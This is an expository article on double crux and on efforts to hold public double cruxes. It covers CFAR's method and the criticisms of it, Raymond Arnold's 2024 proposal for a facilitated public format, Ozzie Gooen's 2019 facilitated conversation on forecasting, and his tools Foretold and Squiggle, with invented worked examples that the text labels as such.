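# “Can We Build a Better Public Doublecrux?”: Raymond Arnold's Proposal and Ozzie Gooen's Tools for Group Reasoning

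## What double crux is and why people wanted to see it done in public

*Can we build a better Public Doublecrux?* is a short post that Raymond Arnold published on 11 May 2024 on LessWrong, a forum about reasoning and artificial intelligence. Arnold works on the LessWrong team and posts there as Raemon. In double crux, two people who disagree look for the question whose answer would change both their minds. The post collects ideas for doing this in front of an audience. Ozzie Gooen's separate contributions to the subject are a facilitated conversation in 2019 and the forecasting software he built.

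Double crux comes from the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), a nonprofit that runs reasoning workshops and has taught the method since at least 2015. By the time Arnold wrote his post, people on LessWrong had been arguing for more than six years about whether the method works and why so few examples were public.

### How the method works

A belief is a crux for another belief if changing your mind about the first would also change your mind about the second. Most beliefs have several cruxes, many too obvious to mention. In LessWrong's wiki entry on the term, Bensinger, Arnold and gjm suggest that your cruxes for "it's raining" might include seeing and feeling the water come down, and not being in a dream. People are unlikely to argue about whether they are dreaming. To settle a dispute, you need to find the cruxes that the other person denies.

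A double crux is a crux that two people share but disagree about whether it is true. In an example from LessWrong's *Double-Crux* page, two people disagree about whether a lake is safe for swimming because one thinks it has crocodiles and the other doesn't. Either would change their mind about swimming if persuaded about the crocodiles.

*Double Crux* (January 2017), by Duncan Sabien, then an instructor at CFAR, was the first full public explanation. You believe A, say that middle school students should wear uniforms, and your partner believes not-A. Together you look for a statement B that you believe and your partner does not, such that you would give up A if B turned out to be false, and your partner would accept A if B turned out to be true. Settling B would then settle A for both of you, so you can investigate B instead. Sabien's candidate for B is that uniforms soften class distinctions,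 because rich and poor students can't judge each other as easily by their clothes.

CFAR's handbook breaks the search for a double crux into five steps, which a quarrel over washing-up can illustrate. Sabien mentions housemates who clash over cleanliness as a suitable case, but the details here are invented.

1. *Find a disagreement.* Nadia wants a house rule against leaving dishes in the sink overnight. Tom, who shares the house, thinks they don't need one. A difference in confidence would also do, for instance if one of them were 60% sure of something and the other 90%.
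2. *Operationalize it*, which means restating a vague claim so that an observation could settle it. Sabien recommends specific cases, and actions over general judgments. "Tom is a slob" has to go. What remains is whether to adopt the rule for the coming month.
3. *Look for double cruxes.* Each of them first writes a list alone, so as not to anchor on the other's. Nadia writes that dirty pans stop her from cooking breakfast before work. Tom writes that he gets home too tired to wash up, and that nobody needs the pans before he gets to them in the morning. When they compare lists, both turn out to depend on the same thing: whether dishes left overnight regularly get in the way of breakfast. Nadia would drop the rule if they don't, and Tom would accept it if they do.
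4. *Resonate.* Each imagines living with either answer and watches for reluctance. Tom pictures one spoiled breakfast in two weeks and finds that he would still refuse the rule. Nadia admits that she wouldn't insist on it over one breakfast. "Regularly" therefore needs a number, and they settle on three mornings out of fourteen. A sheet of paper goes on the fridge, and Nadia marks it whenever she has to wash a pan before she can cook. At three marks or more Tom accepts the rule; at two or fewer Nadia drops it.
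5. *Repeat.* Suppose the two weeks end with one mark and Nadia still wants the rule. Then breakfast was not her crux, or not her only one, and they go back to the lists.

Sabien counts that last outcome as a success. Under the modest standard in *Double Crux* (2022), the handbook chapter that LessWrong carried that year, two people have won once they agree on the same if-then statements, even if nobody yet knows whether the "if" part is true. Nadia and Tom had met that standard before they put the paper on the fridge.

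The argument for double crux is mostly about incentives. Someone who wants to win a debate has reason to hide what their view depends on, perhaps by listing it among eleven supporting points, and their opponent wastes effort guessing which one matters. Each person knows the structure of their own beliefs far better than the other does, so both save a lot of work by disclosing it. They will only do this if they trust each other, so Sabien's prerequisites are demanding. Both people need to take seriously that they may be wrong, assume good faith, be curious, and believe that the question has an answer. Sabien gives a public political debate as an example of the opposite dynamic, which makes an audience seem like an awkward addition.

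### The argument over whether it works

In September 2017, Arnold tried to explain in *Musings on Double Crux (and “Productive Disagreement”)* why the method had hardly spread beyond people close to CFAR, who mostly learned it by word of mouth. He found that it was hard to practice. People at local meetups often agreed too much already, or discovered as soon as they started talking that they did not hold their opinions very strongly. When they did disagree, it was sometimes over moral intuitions that facts could not settle. Online there was plenty of disagreement but too little trust. He seemed most bothered that people he respected had long-running, unresolved disputes, such as the one between the economist Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky, LessWrong's founder.

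His remedy at the time was to move heated disputes out of public view. The two people would talk privately, where neither had to worry about losing face, then publish a short statement both had approved.

Some commenters were skeptical. Said Achmiz, a frequent critic of CFAR on the site, wrote that he saw no clear benefit in the descriptions and no public examples of anyone using the method, let alone successfully. He wanted to read at least three real disagreements that had not been staged as demonstrations. Sabien answered with situations in which the method should help: a passenger who objects to the driver's road rage, housemates arguing about mess, and colleagues dividing a $10,000 grant. Achmiz replied that these were hypothetical and had made him more confident that the method was not very useful. Another commenter, who had tried double crux without success, reported that two attempts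 to discuss a practical issue had turned into theoretical discussions of how to add up different people's welfare.

A user called clone of saturn doubted that the problem came up often. They argued that reasonable people's disagreements are usually either too easy to need the method, because both people would accept what Wikipedia says, or too hard for it, because they are about values. Sabien pointed to roughly a thousand CFAR alumni and to the commenters who had found the method useful, which clone of saturn compared to testimony from believers in homeopathy.

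Arnold thought there were so few public examples because double crux goes best on something like a private walk. A public one needs a topic that matters enough for people to use the method in earnest, but not so much that they worry about how they look. Other commenters added that people who change their minds in public give hostile readers something to use against them, and that conversations that change minds tend to include remarks that sound absurd or offensive out of context.

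There had been at least one live demonstration, by the blogger Sarah Constantin. One viewer, hamnox, noticed that neither participant was representing the audience, so they could have changed each other's minds without discussing anything hamnox considered relevant. Another viewer had learned more about the method from watching than from any written explanation, including Sabien's. Arnold makes similar points in *Can we build a better Public Doublecrux?* (2024). His main reason for wanting an audience is that a live conversation can show mental moves that are hard to write down, and one of his main worries is that people who pursue their own cruxes become hard to follow.

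*Contra double crux* (Lewis, 2017), the most thorough criticism, appeared on 8 October 2017 and argued that shared cruxes are rare on the subjects where reasonable people differ. Gregory Lewis, who posted as Thrasymachus, thought that most carefully considered beliefs rest on many reasons of moderate weight. A typical atheist who lost the best argument against the existence of God would still be an atheist. If one person seldom has a crux, two people will share one much less often. A crux can also matter more to one person than to the other. Lewis had a bet with the researcher Carl Shulman about the quality of work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety group. Losing would have changed Lewis's mind substantially, but he saw no reason to expect the same of Shulman.

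In a later comment he offered a test. If C is strictly a crux for B, then giving up C means giving up B, so B cannot be true for you unless C is. Your probability for B therefore cannot exceed your probability for C:

P(B) ≤ P(C)

Someone who is 90% sure that a tax rise would be bad, but only 60% sure of the supposed crux that it would cause a recession, has made a mistake somewhere. Lewis predicted that at least a quarter of the cruxes people name would show this kind of mismatch, which would mean they are just strong considerations. He preferred a method he had seen good philosophers use, in which each side offers its strongest considerations. The two sides then rank these by how much each could change someone's confidence, and work down the list. No item has to be decisive or shared.

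CFAR's instructors accepted some of these criticisms and disputed others. Eli Tyre, who had done the most work on the method that year, agreed that people often fail to find a double crux. But he said a single crux held by one of the two people is enough to move the conversation forward, which CFAR was by then teaching in its class. Tyre also thought a belief can have a crux even if you hold it for many reasons. For example, you may have a dozen reasons to think that gravity accelerates a falling object at 9.8 meters per second squared, but they all become irrelevant if you learn that you are on the moon.

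Sabien complained that Lewis had ignored CFAR's experience. CFAR had taught the method to several hundred people at workshops, and to well over a thousand counting shorter classes, and Sabien believed that more of them had found it useful than had struggled with it. Lewis answered that people who had chosen to attend, and had often paid thousands of dollars, would give much the same approving reports even if the method did nothing.

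CFAR gave workshop pairs about twenty minutes to choose a disagreement and try the technique, then handed out a short questionnaire. Of 124 participants, 49% said they had found a double crux. This seems to conflict with the idea that double cruxes are very rare, although the pairs picked their own topics and graded themselves. People who found a double crux rated the value of the conversation at 8.08 out of 10, and people who did not rated it at 7.56. If the gap is really that small, most of the benefit probably comes from something other than finding the shared crux, such as the cooperative attitude the exercise requires. Lewis held this view, and Tyre said roughly the same about single cruxes. The success rate may be higher with more time. CFAR instructors told Mark Xu, as he reports in *Training Regime Day 9* (2020), that they had always found a double crux when they looked for one, though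 it sometimes took more than five hours.

The two sides may also have had different disagreements in mind. Lewis was thinking of questions like the existence of God. Tyre thought the ideal case was two people with similar goals deciding what to do, and Dan, also on CFAR's staff, gave similar examples, such as two co-founders who disagree about what their startup should focus on. The method looks much more plausible for decisions like these than for disagreements in general. It still hasn't been properly tested for either, and according to the 2022 handbook chapter it "has yet to receive formal study."

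Arnold has kept the idea of a crux and applied it more widely. In *Finding Cruxes* (February 2026), he discusses long, confusing projects, where a person can work for years without learning that the work was useless. He wants to find out as early as possible when he is wrong, and he warns that the obvious measures of progress can be misleading.

### The front-page experiment

The day after Lewis's criticism, Arnold published a real attempt at double crux, *Double Crux Example* (2017). It reproduces his exchange with gjm, a longtime LessWrong user, about whether the site's front page should prominently display *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, a fan fiction novel by Yudkowsky that had brought many readers to the site. Arnold favored the idea and gjm opposed it.

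They made progress quickly at first. Both agreed that regular users did not need the novel on their front page, so the question was only about newcomers. Arnold then said his main crux was how many people the novel inspires to become more ambitious, compared with how many promising people see fan fiction and leave. He said he would change his mind if too many left. In reply, gjm sorted newcomers into five groups, from those the book inspires to those who laugh at it and tell their friends, and proposed that the double crux was probably the balance of benefits and harms across the groups.

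But gjm doubted this was much use. Nobody knew how big the groups were, or how to weigh one inspired reader against several lost ones, and "add up all the consequences" is an answer to almost any question about what to do. The best test they could devise was a survey asking LessWrong readers how far the novel and other writings had changed their ambitions. Arnold expected both of them to treat the result as evidence but neither to find it conclusive. By the end, gjm had moved slightly toward Arnold's position but still thought the display did more harm than good.

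One reader could not tell what the exercise had achieved, and asked what would go in the "after" column of a table showing the two participants' answers before and after it. Arnold was surprised, because he thought the last two rounds had been "basically nothing but resolution." He explained that the purpose was to replace the original question with another that would answer it, namely whether more than X% of the novel's readers had found their lives radically changed for the better.

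Arnold has a point by Sabien's standard, under which agreeing on the if-then statement is supposed to count as success. But he and gjm never gave X a value, so no survey result could have settled whether either of them should change sides. They stopped before the step where Nadia and Tom chose three mornings out of fourteen. The reader's complaint seems fair to that extent.

Publishing the exchange let someone outside it add evidence, which a private walk would not have allowed. About a month later, another LessWrong member replied with *Revisiting HPMOR*. The member reported finding the site through the novel, not the other way round, and guessed that few of the people the novel might attract would first come across it on LessWrong. This single case supported something gjm had only been able to guess.

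## The 2024 proposal and the responses to it

Arnold wrote his proposal shortly before the first LessOnline (31 May to 2 June 2024), a festival for bloggers and their readers that the LessWrong team runs in Berkeley. He wanted at least one or two of the festival's sessions to be public double cruxes. The first version of *Can we build a better Public Doublecrux?* was a quick take, LessWrong's format for short informal notes. The full post added a third problem to the original two and a longer discussion of debate.

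### Why in public, and why not a debate

Arnold wanted an audience partly so that people could watch mental moves that are hard to describe in writing, but he had two other reasons. People enjoy seeing well-known, intelligent people talk about ideas, and he thought a festival should offer some version of that. He also cared about the event's culture and hoped visitors would see "a place where people earnestly move towards the truth" and don't use rhetorical tricks on each other.

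These reasons conflict somewhat. To learn from the mental moves, viewers need to see a real conversation, including its hesitations and wrong turns. But the well-known guests who draw a crowd also have the most to lose by hesitating in public.

Arnold defined debate as trying to change your opponent's mind or the public's, and double crux as working with a partner to find out whether each of you should change your own. Several people he knew had argued that debate belongs in a truth-seeking culture, and he mostly agreed. He thought it was fine for each person to present the best case for one side, as opposing lawyers do in a trial, so long as the process as a whole moved toward the truth. He also approved of adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree investigate the question together.

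He suspected that many forms of debate are "kinda bad for the epistemic souls" of the participants, because people who champion an idea seem to get tunnel vision about it. He preferred debates in long written pieces, since charisma counts for more in person. He offered this as an impression and gave no examples.

Public double cruxes had problems too. In *Can we build a better Public Doublecrux?*, Arnold described three that he had seen:

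- The audience makes the conversation awkward. It is harder to look for the truth in front of a crowd you would like to persuade, or at least not sound stupid to.
- Many participants had never really understood or accepted the method, so they drifted into ordinary debate or "just kinda talking."
- When two people really are changing their minds, observers can't follow them. The pair adopt idiosyncratic ways of framing the question, which even they find hard to understand, and pursue their own cruxes into details that seem irrelevant to most people.

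The difficulty of following the pair is probably the hardest problem to fix, because it grows as the two people get closer to what would change their own minds. Nadia and Tom did well to narrow their quarrel to whether three breakfasts would be spoiled in fourteen days. But a third housemate who objects to dirty dishes because they attract mice would learn nothing useful from the marks on the fridge.

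### Two rooms and two or three facilitators

To reduce the awkwardness, Arnold suggested putting the pair in a "nice cozy room" with video cameras and broadcasting the conversation live to everyone else at the festival. He expected this to help only partly, which seems right. The pair would not see the audience's faces or hear their laughter, but they would still know who was watching, and a video is easier to quote against them than something they said on a stage.

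One facilitator would sit with the pair and steer the conversation without arguing for either side. The facilitator would first get each person to state their basic position, then help them sort out differences in their concepts, for example by asking whether one could paraphrase the other's view. Arnold wrote that people had tried this before and that it seemed to go well when the facilitator prepared. Facilitation is his main answer to the problem of participants who don't really know the method, since the facilitator can notice when they start debating.

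The facilitator may also have to stop one person from dominating. *Better debates* (TsviBT, 2023), posted on LessWrong a year earlier, had proposed free-flowing conversations. A commenter who had held a leadership role in a small political party warned that without time limits, the better speaker or the one more willing to steamroll tends to take over, and wanted structured rounds with a limit on how many claims each side could argue. Another reader thought time limits were unnecessary because a moderator could pause the conversation and let the other person respond. A third suggested turns of about twenty minutes in which one person has total control and can question or interrupt the other. A moderator would probably suit a double crux better than fixed time limits, because the pair can't know in advance how long a promising crux will take to examine.

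A second facilitator, and perhaps a third, would stay with the audience and keep track of what confused them. Audience members would use a live Google Doc to write questions and organize the threads of the conversation. The facilitator in the private room would occasionally and discreetly check the document, put some of the questions to the pair, and summarize the state of the discussion for viewers. In the quick take, Arnold also suggested asking the pair to recap which threads were open and what they hoped to get from the current digression. These measures are all meant to make the conversation easier to follow.

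TsviBT suggested having one or two discourse facilitators guide the conversation while a separate technical team checked easily checkable claims, found statistics, defined terms, filtered audience comments and kept a visible list of cruxes. Each debater could also bring a second, someone familiar with their position who could look things up or step in to make a point. Arnold's version needs fewer people, but nobody in it has the job of checking facts. That could matter a lot if two people agree that their dispute depends on a number neither of them knows, since a researcher might find it before the session ends.

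The live document may work less well than it sounds. *Zoom setup* describes an online workshop where the organizers put a shared Google Doc beside a video call. Whenever someone edited higher up the page, everyone else's text moved, and adding page and section breaks only made the document feel more fragmented. People also had to look away from the video to use it. They preferred the built-in chat, although it was chaotic, because it was right in front of them. The organizers concluded that it was best to keep a document ready but offer it only if participants asked. Arnold's audience would be in one place with a facilitator, so one person could do all the typing while the others called out or handed in questions, which would avoid most of the trouble with simultaneous editing. Viewers would still have to choose between following the conversation and organizing it.

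The private room is supposed to let the pair forget about the audience, but every question from the document reminds them of it. A recap may also interrupt them just as they start to make progress. Arnold seems to have been aware of this problem, since he wanted the facilitator to check the document discreetly. Saving the questions for a few planned breaks might be better, though confused viewers would then have to wait.

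A public double crux could be run with a video link and a Google Doc. It mainly requires two participants and two or three facilitators, at least one of whom has prepared. Arnold thought the most important part of the proposal was treating public double crux as an unsolved "product development" problem. He wanted trial runs with different participants and audiences to find out what goes wrong and fix it.

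TsviBT, who described the ideas in *Better debates* as armchair speculation, had also called for repeated experiments, starting with debates about concrete questions with plenty of data, such as whether a particular food is bad for you. Once the support staff were clearly helping, organizers could try more abstract topics, such as rival theories in linguistics, and only later policy disputes and AI. This seems like good advice for Arnold's format too. If a double crux about a vitamin supplement fails, the format is probably at fault, whereas one about AI policy could fail for many reasons.

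Arnold didn't say how he would judge a trial. One simple test would be to ask viewers afterwards to write down each participant's crux, then compare their answers with the participants' own. Running some sessions without the audience facilitator would help show whether the role was worth a person's time.

Such trials are easier to propose than to run. One reader of *Better debates* announced that they would turn it into a YouTube series, and someone later asked them why the series had stalled. Arnold said he wasn't sure he would pursue his own proposal, and asked for ideas and volunteers.

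### Changing how the participants feel

Someone who replied to the quick take liked the idea. They said they watch intelligent people argue in order to absorb what those people know, including the parts that are hard to put into words. But as the argument heats up, they feel drawn to one side and end up thinking more about their own bias than about the points. This gives some support to Arnold's claim about what audiences can learn. It also suggests that a calmer format could help viewers by reducing something like the tunnel vision he had worried about in debaters.

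The same person suggested a bonding exercise for participants who aren't already close friends. They might play a video game on the same team or solve a physical problem together, and so learn what it feels like to work with each other toward a common goal. The exercise would take perhaps an hour and could build trust, one of the things Sabien thought the method needs. But it wouldn't help the audience understand the discussion, and might even make it slightly harder to follow, because people who get on well explain less to each other.

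A commenter on the full post thought the main obstacles were pride, embarrassment and the association with debate, which could turn the conversation into a dominance contest. The commenter proposed that the two participants announce publicly before starting that they intended to discover the truth together and that, since their views differed, at least one of them had a chance to learn something. They would also commit to helping each other reason better.

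A pledge is easy to make, and the facilitator could cite it when the conversation turns into a debate. But many of the people Arnold had in mind did not understand the method, and a pledge would not teach it to them. It may also give participants a new way to perform for the audience, since someone who has just told a crowd that they are eager to learn will look stubborn if they don't change their mind, even if they were right.

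One commenter on *Better debates* suspected that debates are mainly status contests and wanted a new term for any conversation designed to find the truth. Arnold also considered a new name, thinking of calling doublecrux "Common Crux" in his post, but decided that this would probably confuse people more than it helped.

Another reader of *Better debates* suggested having the audience vote on how clearly each participant had presented a position, with more weight given to votes from people who agreed with that position both before and after the debate. A participant could then win praise for presenting a view well even after abandoning it halfway through. The idea is clever because it removes much of the penalty for changing your mind. But it rewards good presentation, which is close to what Arnold was trying to get away from, and TsviBT did not want any voting for a winner.

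### A tree of claims

One commenter on Arnold's post wanted the participants to build an argument map, a diagram that breaks a dispute into claims and shows which support or oppose which. The commenter's model was Arguman. *Improving online discourse*, a post on a humane technology forum, describes Arguman as free and open-source software. Each claim in the map would respond to the one above it. During the event, participants could add claims or ask each other to reword existing ones, and nested bullet points in a Google Doc would be enough to display the map.

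This would help viewers who lose the thread and leave a useful document, which the commenter saw as an advantage in itself. But it would also give the pair a second task while they are trying to think. TsviBT had left the mapping to support staff, which seems wiser. Whoever draws the tree would need to mark the cruxes, since a list of replies doesn't show which ones would change anyone's mind.

### Does it have to be live?

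Another commenter agreed that double crux sounded better than debate but asked why the event should be live, apart from saving the time and money that editing takes.

It is a good question, especially since the design has the audience watching a video anyway. A recording can show mental moves as well as a broadcast can, provided the editor doesn't cut them. The strongest argument for a live event is that viewers can say when they are lost while there is still time to help them. But even that may not require a broadcast, since the pair could record for half an hour, show the result to a few test viewers, and answer their questions in the next recording. TsviBT had recommended several rounds for a related reason, to give people time to collect data and think about each other's views.

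The commenter who suggested the pledge offered an alternative in which two people would record their double crux privately, in their own time. They would publish the recording and get "major kudos" if the double crux succeeded, and otherwise report only that it had failed. Over time, people would build reputations for succeeding at double crux and have less reason to try to win debates.

This would make participants much safer than a broadcast would, because nobody could quote an awkward moment from a conversation that went badly. The public would also know the success rate, because failures would still be reported. This arrangement resembles the remedy Arnold had favored in 2017.

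But the published conversations would be a biased sample. Suppose ten pairs try and five succeed, about the rate in CFAR's workshops. Viewers would see only the five successes. If all five pairs began by paraphrasing each other, viewers might conclude that paraphrasing works, although the five failed pairs might have done it too. The failures would be at least as useful as the successes for the trial runs Arnold wanted, since he was looking for problems to fix. The organizers could study the failed conversations privately, but viewers would still be unable to compare them with the successful ones.

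A reputation for success would also encourage people to choose easy topics and agreeable partners. This commenter defined success more strictly than Sabien had: the two people should end up agreeing on the truth of the matter, or at least with significantly more coherent views. Nadia and Tom would not have met that standard on the day they put the paper on the fridge. The standard also gives two people who are close to agreement a reason to declare it early.

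The most detailed alternative does away with the conversation. Its author had first posted it as a comment on *Better debates*, where readers voted it up, and brought it to Arnold's attention in 2024. It works like this:

1. Both participants independently write a statement of up to 10,000 words. They exchange statements simultaneously, through an intermediary if necessary, so that neither can read the other's first.
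2. Each takes a day to revise, repairing the weak points the other statement has exposed and attacking the other side's weak points in advance. Then they exchange again.
3. They continue until both feel they have expressed their position well and don't need to change anything more. The commenter compared this to a Nash equilibrium, a situation in which neither side can do better by changing only its own choice.
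4. The public gets the final versions side by side.

Both participants write to persuade the public rather than each other. The commenter expected this to keep them honest and leave only the best arguments, because a claim that the other side can easily disprove won't persuade anyone.

The format would avoid two of the problems Arnold raised, because nobody has to think in front of a crowd and both texts are written for outsiders. It also fits his preference for written debate. But each participant would spend several days becoming a better advocate for one view, which he feared would narrow people's thinking, and the procedure doesn't require either of them to find a crux.

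The expectation that only good arguments survive also seems too optimistic. A false claim that takes one sentence to make and 3,000 words to refute may survive because the other side can't spare the space. The revisions may also never settle if the word limit is tight. Suppose one writer has room to defend either the cost of a policy or its safety, and the other has room to attack only one of them. The attacker will want to attack whichever point the defender has neglected, and the defender will then want to defend that point instead, so one of them always has a reason to rewrite. In practice they would probably stop when they got tired. Another reader of *Better debates* suggested flagging claims that a deeper investigation has refuted and showing who carried it out, which would partly remedy the problem of false claims, at least in a text forum.

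Arnold thought the protocol might suit a festival about blogging, but he also needed something interesting to watch in person. He suggested that two attendees might exchange their statements beforehand, and that an interviewer or facilitator could then lead a panel at the festival about what they had taken away from the exchange. This would give the audience clear positions and a live event, but most of the thinking would happen before anyone was watching. The commenter offered to help and asked Arnold to let them know how it went.

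## Ozzie Gooen's 2019 conversation and the software he built

Five years before Arnold asked for trial runs, Gooen took part in a facilitated disagreement with Matthew Gray, known on LessWrong as Vaniver. An anonymous facilitator guided the discussion, and a small audience listened and occasionally spoke up. Jacob Lagerros published the edited transcript on 30 July 2019 as *Conversation on forecasting with Vaniver and Ozzie Gooen*.

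Lagerros described the session as inspired by double crux. He thought it was a loss that so few conversations in which people change their minds reach the internet. Achmiz had made a similar complaint about double crux in 2017.

### Does forecasting need better software?

Gooen was building a website where groups could record predictions and score them later. He thought good software could make forecasting much more useful, especially to organizations in effective altruism, a movement that tries to find how to do the most good with limited money and time. Vaniver liked the idea of forecasting but doubted that a lack of software was holding it back. His main example was prediction markets, where people bet on what will happen. They are easy to run, yet many of the places where he wanted them had not adopted them.

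He also doubted that the things people can easily forecast are the things that matter. LessWrong's staff might predict how many posts the site would have next year and still not know whether it was any good. Gooen added that businesses that pay for a forecast may get a number like 87% and have no way to connect it to the rest of their planning. Vaniver pictured an executive who hears the number but still makes the decision in their own head.

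Gooen wasn't very excited about prediction markets either, partly because US law restricted them. He preferred sites where people earn a reputation by being right. He said many people look at all the failed attempts since Robin Hanson began talking about prediction markets and see "a heap of dead bodies," but he thought the attempts had mostly been small. He estimated that PredictionBook, an early site, had taken one or two years of engineering work, and the more active Metaculus three to five.

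Vaniver answered with a saying he attributed to Nintendo, that if a game isn't fun with a programmer's rough drawings, it won't be fun when it's finished. He argued that if forecasting were going to be easy in the ways that mattered, the crude early sites should already have succeeded. Gooen replied that they had succeeded to some extent, since people used them more than almost any other software made for effective altruists.

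The two agreed that the existing tools were crude but disagreed about what the tools' modest success proved. This disagreement is awkward for double crux because more facts about the old tools wouldn't have settled it. Someone would have had to build a much better tool and see whether people used it, which Gooen wanted to do.

### What the facilitator did

Early on, an audience member asked whether to go over the steps of double crux. The facilitator thought the pair were doing well and let them continue, despite having noticed that "forecasting" was becoming a vague word for technology in general.

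The facilitator then asked Vaniver whether he was changing his mind about anything important. Vaniver didn't say yes or no, but said he was now looking for the contexts in which forecasting definitely works, so that he could build out from those. This was a narrower question than the one he had started with, and it probably helped lead to his later change of mind.

After one long speech by Vaniver, Gooen began to answer several points at once. The facilitator stopped him and asked him to summarize Vaniver's main points first. Gooen struggled to separate the remarks in the latest speech from those in the one before. He guessed that Vaniver doubted that a systematic effort could produce many more useful predictions about AI. Vaniver said that he might be excited about such an effort. Without the facilitator's request, Gooen might have spent the next ten minutes arguing against a view that Vaniver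 didn't hold.

Later the facilitator asked Vaniver to imagine being Gooen, doing the same work, and to say which parts he still doubted. Vaniver first thought that they had different personalities. Gooen seemed to enjoy exploring a wide range of possibilities before choosing a few, while Vaniver would have been more interested in which ones were good. His more useful answer was that he had no clear idea of what success would look like in seven years. The facilitator restated this and asked Gooen which part he most wanted to respond to. Gooen defended the exploration as requiring only a few months of thinking and several more of programming.

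After a five-minute break, Vaniver said he was more optimistic about forecasting for effective altruist groups, and later stressed that he had changed his mind. He thought these groups were more interested in such tools than an ordinary business would be, and some of them directed a lot of money. He compared this to selling an obscure tool to Wall Street traders, where a single customer may cover the cost. He remained doubtful about the general market: he wasn't surprised that the grantmaker Open Philanthropy had bought forecasts, but would have been if Exxon had.

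The facilitator then asked what each of them was likely to think about further, and Vaniver tried to summarize what would change Gooen's mind. Gooen accepted two cruxes:

- He would stop if he found a better tool to build. He widened this to any programming project that suited him better and had a higher expected value.
- He would stop if stronger teams had tried and failed. One or two excellent programming teams would be enough, if they had been creative about it.

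Vaniver offered a third, that no conceptual uncertainties remained which they could resolve now, but Gooen couldn't pin down whether he agreed.

When the facilitator asked Gooen to repeat the cruxes he had just heard, he said he was bad at this part and was "a bit panicked because I feel like I'm getting cornered." He felt this way even though the audience was small and apparently friendly and his partner was trying to state his views fairly, so Arnold's worry about awkwardness looks justified. Putting the pair in a separate room wouldn't have removed this pressure, because it came from the facilitator's question.

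The facilitator suggested dropping the third point, but Vaniver wanted to hear more. Gooen thought something in forecasting would probably prove useful, but that it was quite possible that finding it would take too many resources. Vaniver expected most of those resources to go into operationalizing each question. He said sports forecasters had to do this only once because every match resembles the last. Gooen replied that in a healthy system most questions would come from templates too, such as the GDP of every country in every year.

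The conversation was not a successful double crux by the strict definition. The two accepted cruxes were both Gooen's, nobody asked Vaniver for his, and nobody said how to recognize a stronger team. Vaniver did change his mind, but only by separating forecasting for a few interested charities from forecasting for business, which turned out to have different answers. That fits Tyre's view that the search can be useful even if the pair never find a shared crux.

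The transcript is also hard to follow. Gooen warned in the comments that he had given a short pitch of his ideas beforehand, which the transcript omits, so readers see a plan being debated without first seeing it explained. Someone who had watched the conversation live posted a rough summary, but even that got some details wrong, and Gooen and Vaniver corrected them.

Publication brought in new arguments. One reader wrote that forecasting software must look like "a bridge to nowhere" to its intended users, because nobody explains how a forecast would improve their decisions. Another thought this standard was too high, because people value essays even though few can name a decision that a particular essay improved. This reader added that a forecast that changes someone's mind about a topic may affect many later decisions. The first reader replied that most of the value lay in decisions, and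 guessed that good forecasting on projects of $1 billion or more could save about 2% of global GDP.

Vaniver, not Gooen, raised the possibility of software for double crux. He said he would be excited about something "double crux-shaped," but feared it would run into the same problems as argument mapping. He liked that double crux follows the path of a particular conversation and doesn't try to represent everything in two people's minds.

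### Writing estimates down

Gooen instead built Foretold, which he announced on 16 October 2019 in *Introducing Foretold.io*. It offered roughly what someone in the audience had described during the 2019 session, something simple that no existing site allowed. In the example, four friends who wonder when people will next climb Everest spend five minutes setting up a private page where each can record how likely they think the various dates are.

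Most forecasting sites asked for a single percentage or a fairly simple range. Foretold stored a full probability distribution, which shows how likely the forecaster thinks each possible value is. This can reveal disagreements that a single best guess would hide. For example, two people might both name 2030 as the most likely year for an event, while only one of them thinks it could easily take until 2040. According to *Introducing Foretold.io*, groups could make their questions private, and programmers could enter bots that the site scored separately. Researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute used Foretold for internal predictions.

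Members of a Foretold group could see each other's predictions, whereas Metaculus hid them at the time. Gooen thought this could be good or bad, because it makes disagreements easy to find, but people who see a friend's number first may drift toward it.

Recorded distributions show that two people disagree but not why. In Squiggle, a programming language from QURI, people also write out the calculation behind an estimate. *Squiggle Early Access* describes it as a programming-language version of Guesstimate, a simpler tool Gooen had worked on earlier. A line such as "5 to 20" means the writer is 90% confident the true value lies between 5 and 20, and Squiggle carries that uncertainty through the rest of the calculation. A QURI contractor suggests in *What is estimational programming?* that writing estimates as code could help people identify cruxes. If Alice and Bob each write down their model,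 a file-comparison tool can list the lines that differ.

*Squiggle Early Access* uses the number of piano tuners in New York as its example, and a version with invented numbers shows how the comparison would work. Suppose a supplier will open a shop for piano tuners if the city has at least 150 of them. Bob thinks it should open and Alice thinks it shouldn't. They agree that New York has 8.2 million people, and both calculate the number of tuners this way:

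tuners = population × share of people with a piano ÷ pianos per tuner

They disagree about both of the other inputs:

| Input | Alice's 90% range | Alice's middle guess | Bob's 90% range | Bob's middle guess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of people with a piano | 0.25% to 1% | 0.5% | 0.5% to 2% | 1% |
| Pianos per tuner | 500 to 2,000 | 1,000 | 100 to 400 | 200 |

Alice's middle guesses give 41 tuners and Bob's give 410. They can swap one input at a time to find out which disagreement matters. The last column treats the inputs as independent and each range as a lognormal distribution, a bell curve on a logarithmic scale.

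| Share with a piano | Pianos per tuner | Tuners | Chance of at least 150 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice's | Alice's | 41 | 1% |
| Bob's | Alice's | 82 | 16% |
| Alice's | Bob's | 205 | 70% |
| Bob's | Bob's | 410 | 95% |

If Alice adopted Bob's estimate of how many people own pianos, she would still expect too few tuners for the shop, but if she adopted his estimate of how many pianos each tuner looks after, she would expect enough. Likewise, Bob would still favor the shop if he adopted Alice's estimate of ownership, but he would oppose it if he adopted her estimate of pianos per tuner. The number of pianos per tuner is therefore a double crux, and ownership isn't, although their estimates of it differ by a factor of two. They should call a few tuners rather than survey households.

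A list of differing lines would have flagged both inputs equally. Alice and Bob needed the threshold of 150 to tell the inputs apart, just as Nadia and Tom needed a number of spoiled breakfasts. The comparison also worked only because Alice and Bob used the same formula. If Bob had been thinking mainly of concert halls and schools, his model would have had different lines, and they would have had to talk before comparing anything. The numbers also don't show why Bob thinks a tuner looks after only 200 pianos; he may know a tuner or have made the figure up.

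Learning a programming language is a lot to ask of two people who want to settle an argument. QURI tried to make this easier in January 2025 with Squiggle AI. *Introducing Squiggle AI* explains that language models write the estimate, so the user doesn't need to know how to code. This makes estimates easier to produce but could make them less useful for finding cruxes. If Alice accepts assumptions she has never thought about, Bob may end up arguing with the software's guesses instead of hers.

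### Language models as reviewers

By then Gooen had come to see AI as a way to improve how people reason. In *ozziegooen's Shortform*, his collection of short LessWrong posts, he wrote that he would readily suggest spending $10 billion to get a better idea of what to do about AI safety, if money could buy one. He favored the more concrete aim to "make better epistemic tools, using AI," partly because strategy is hard to buy.

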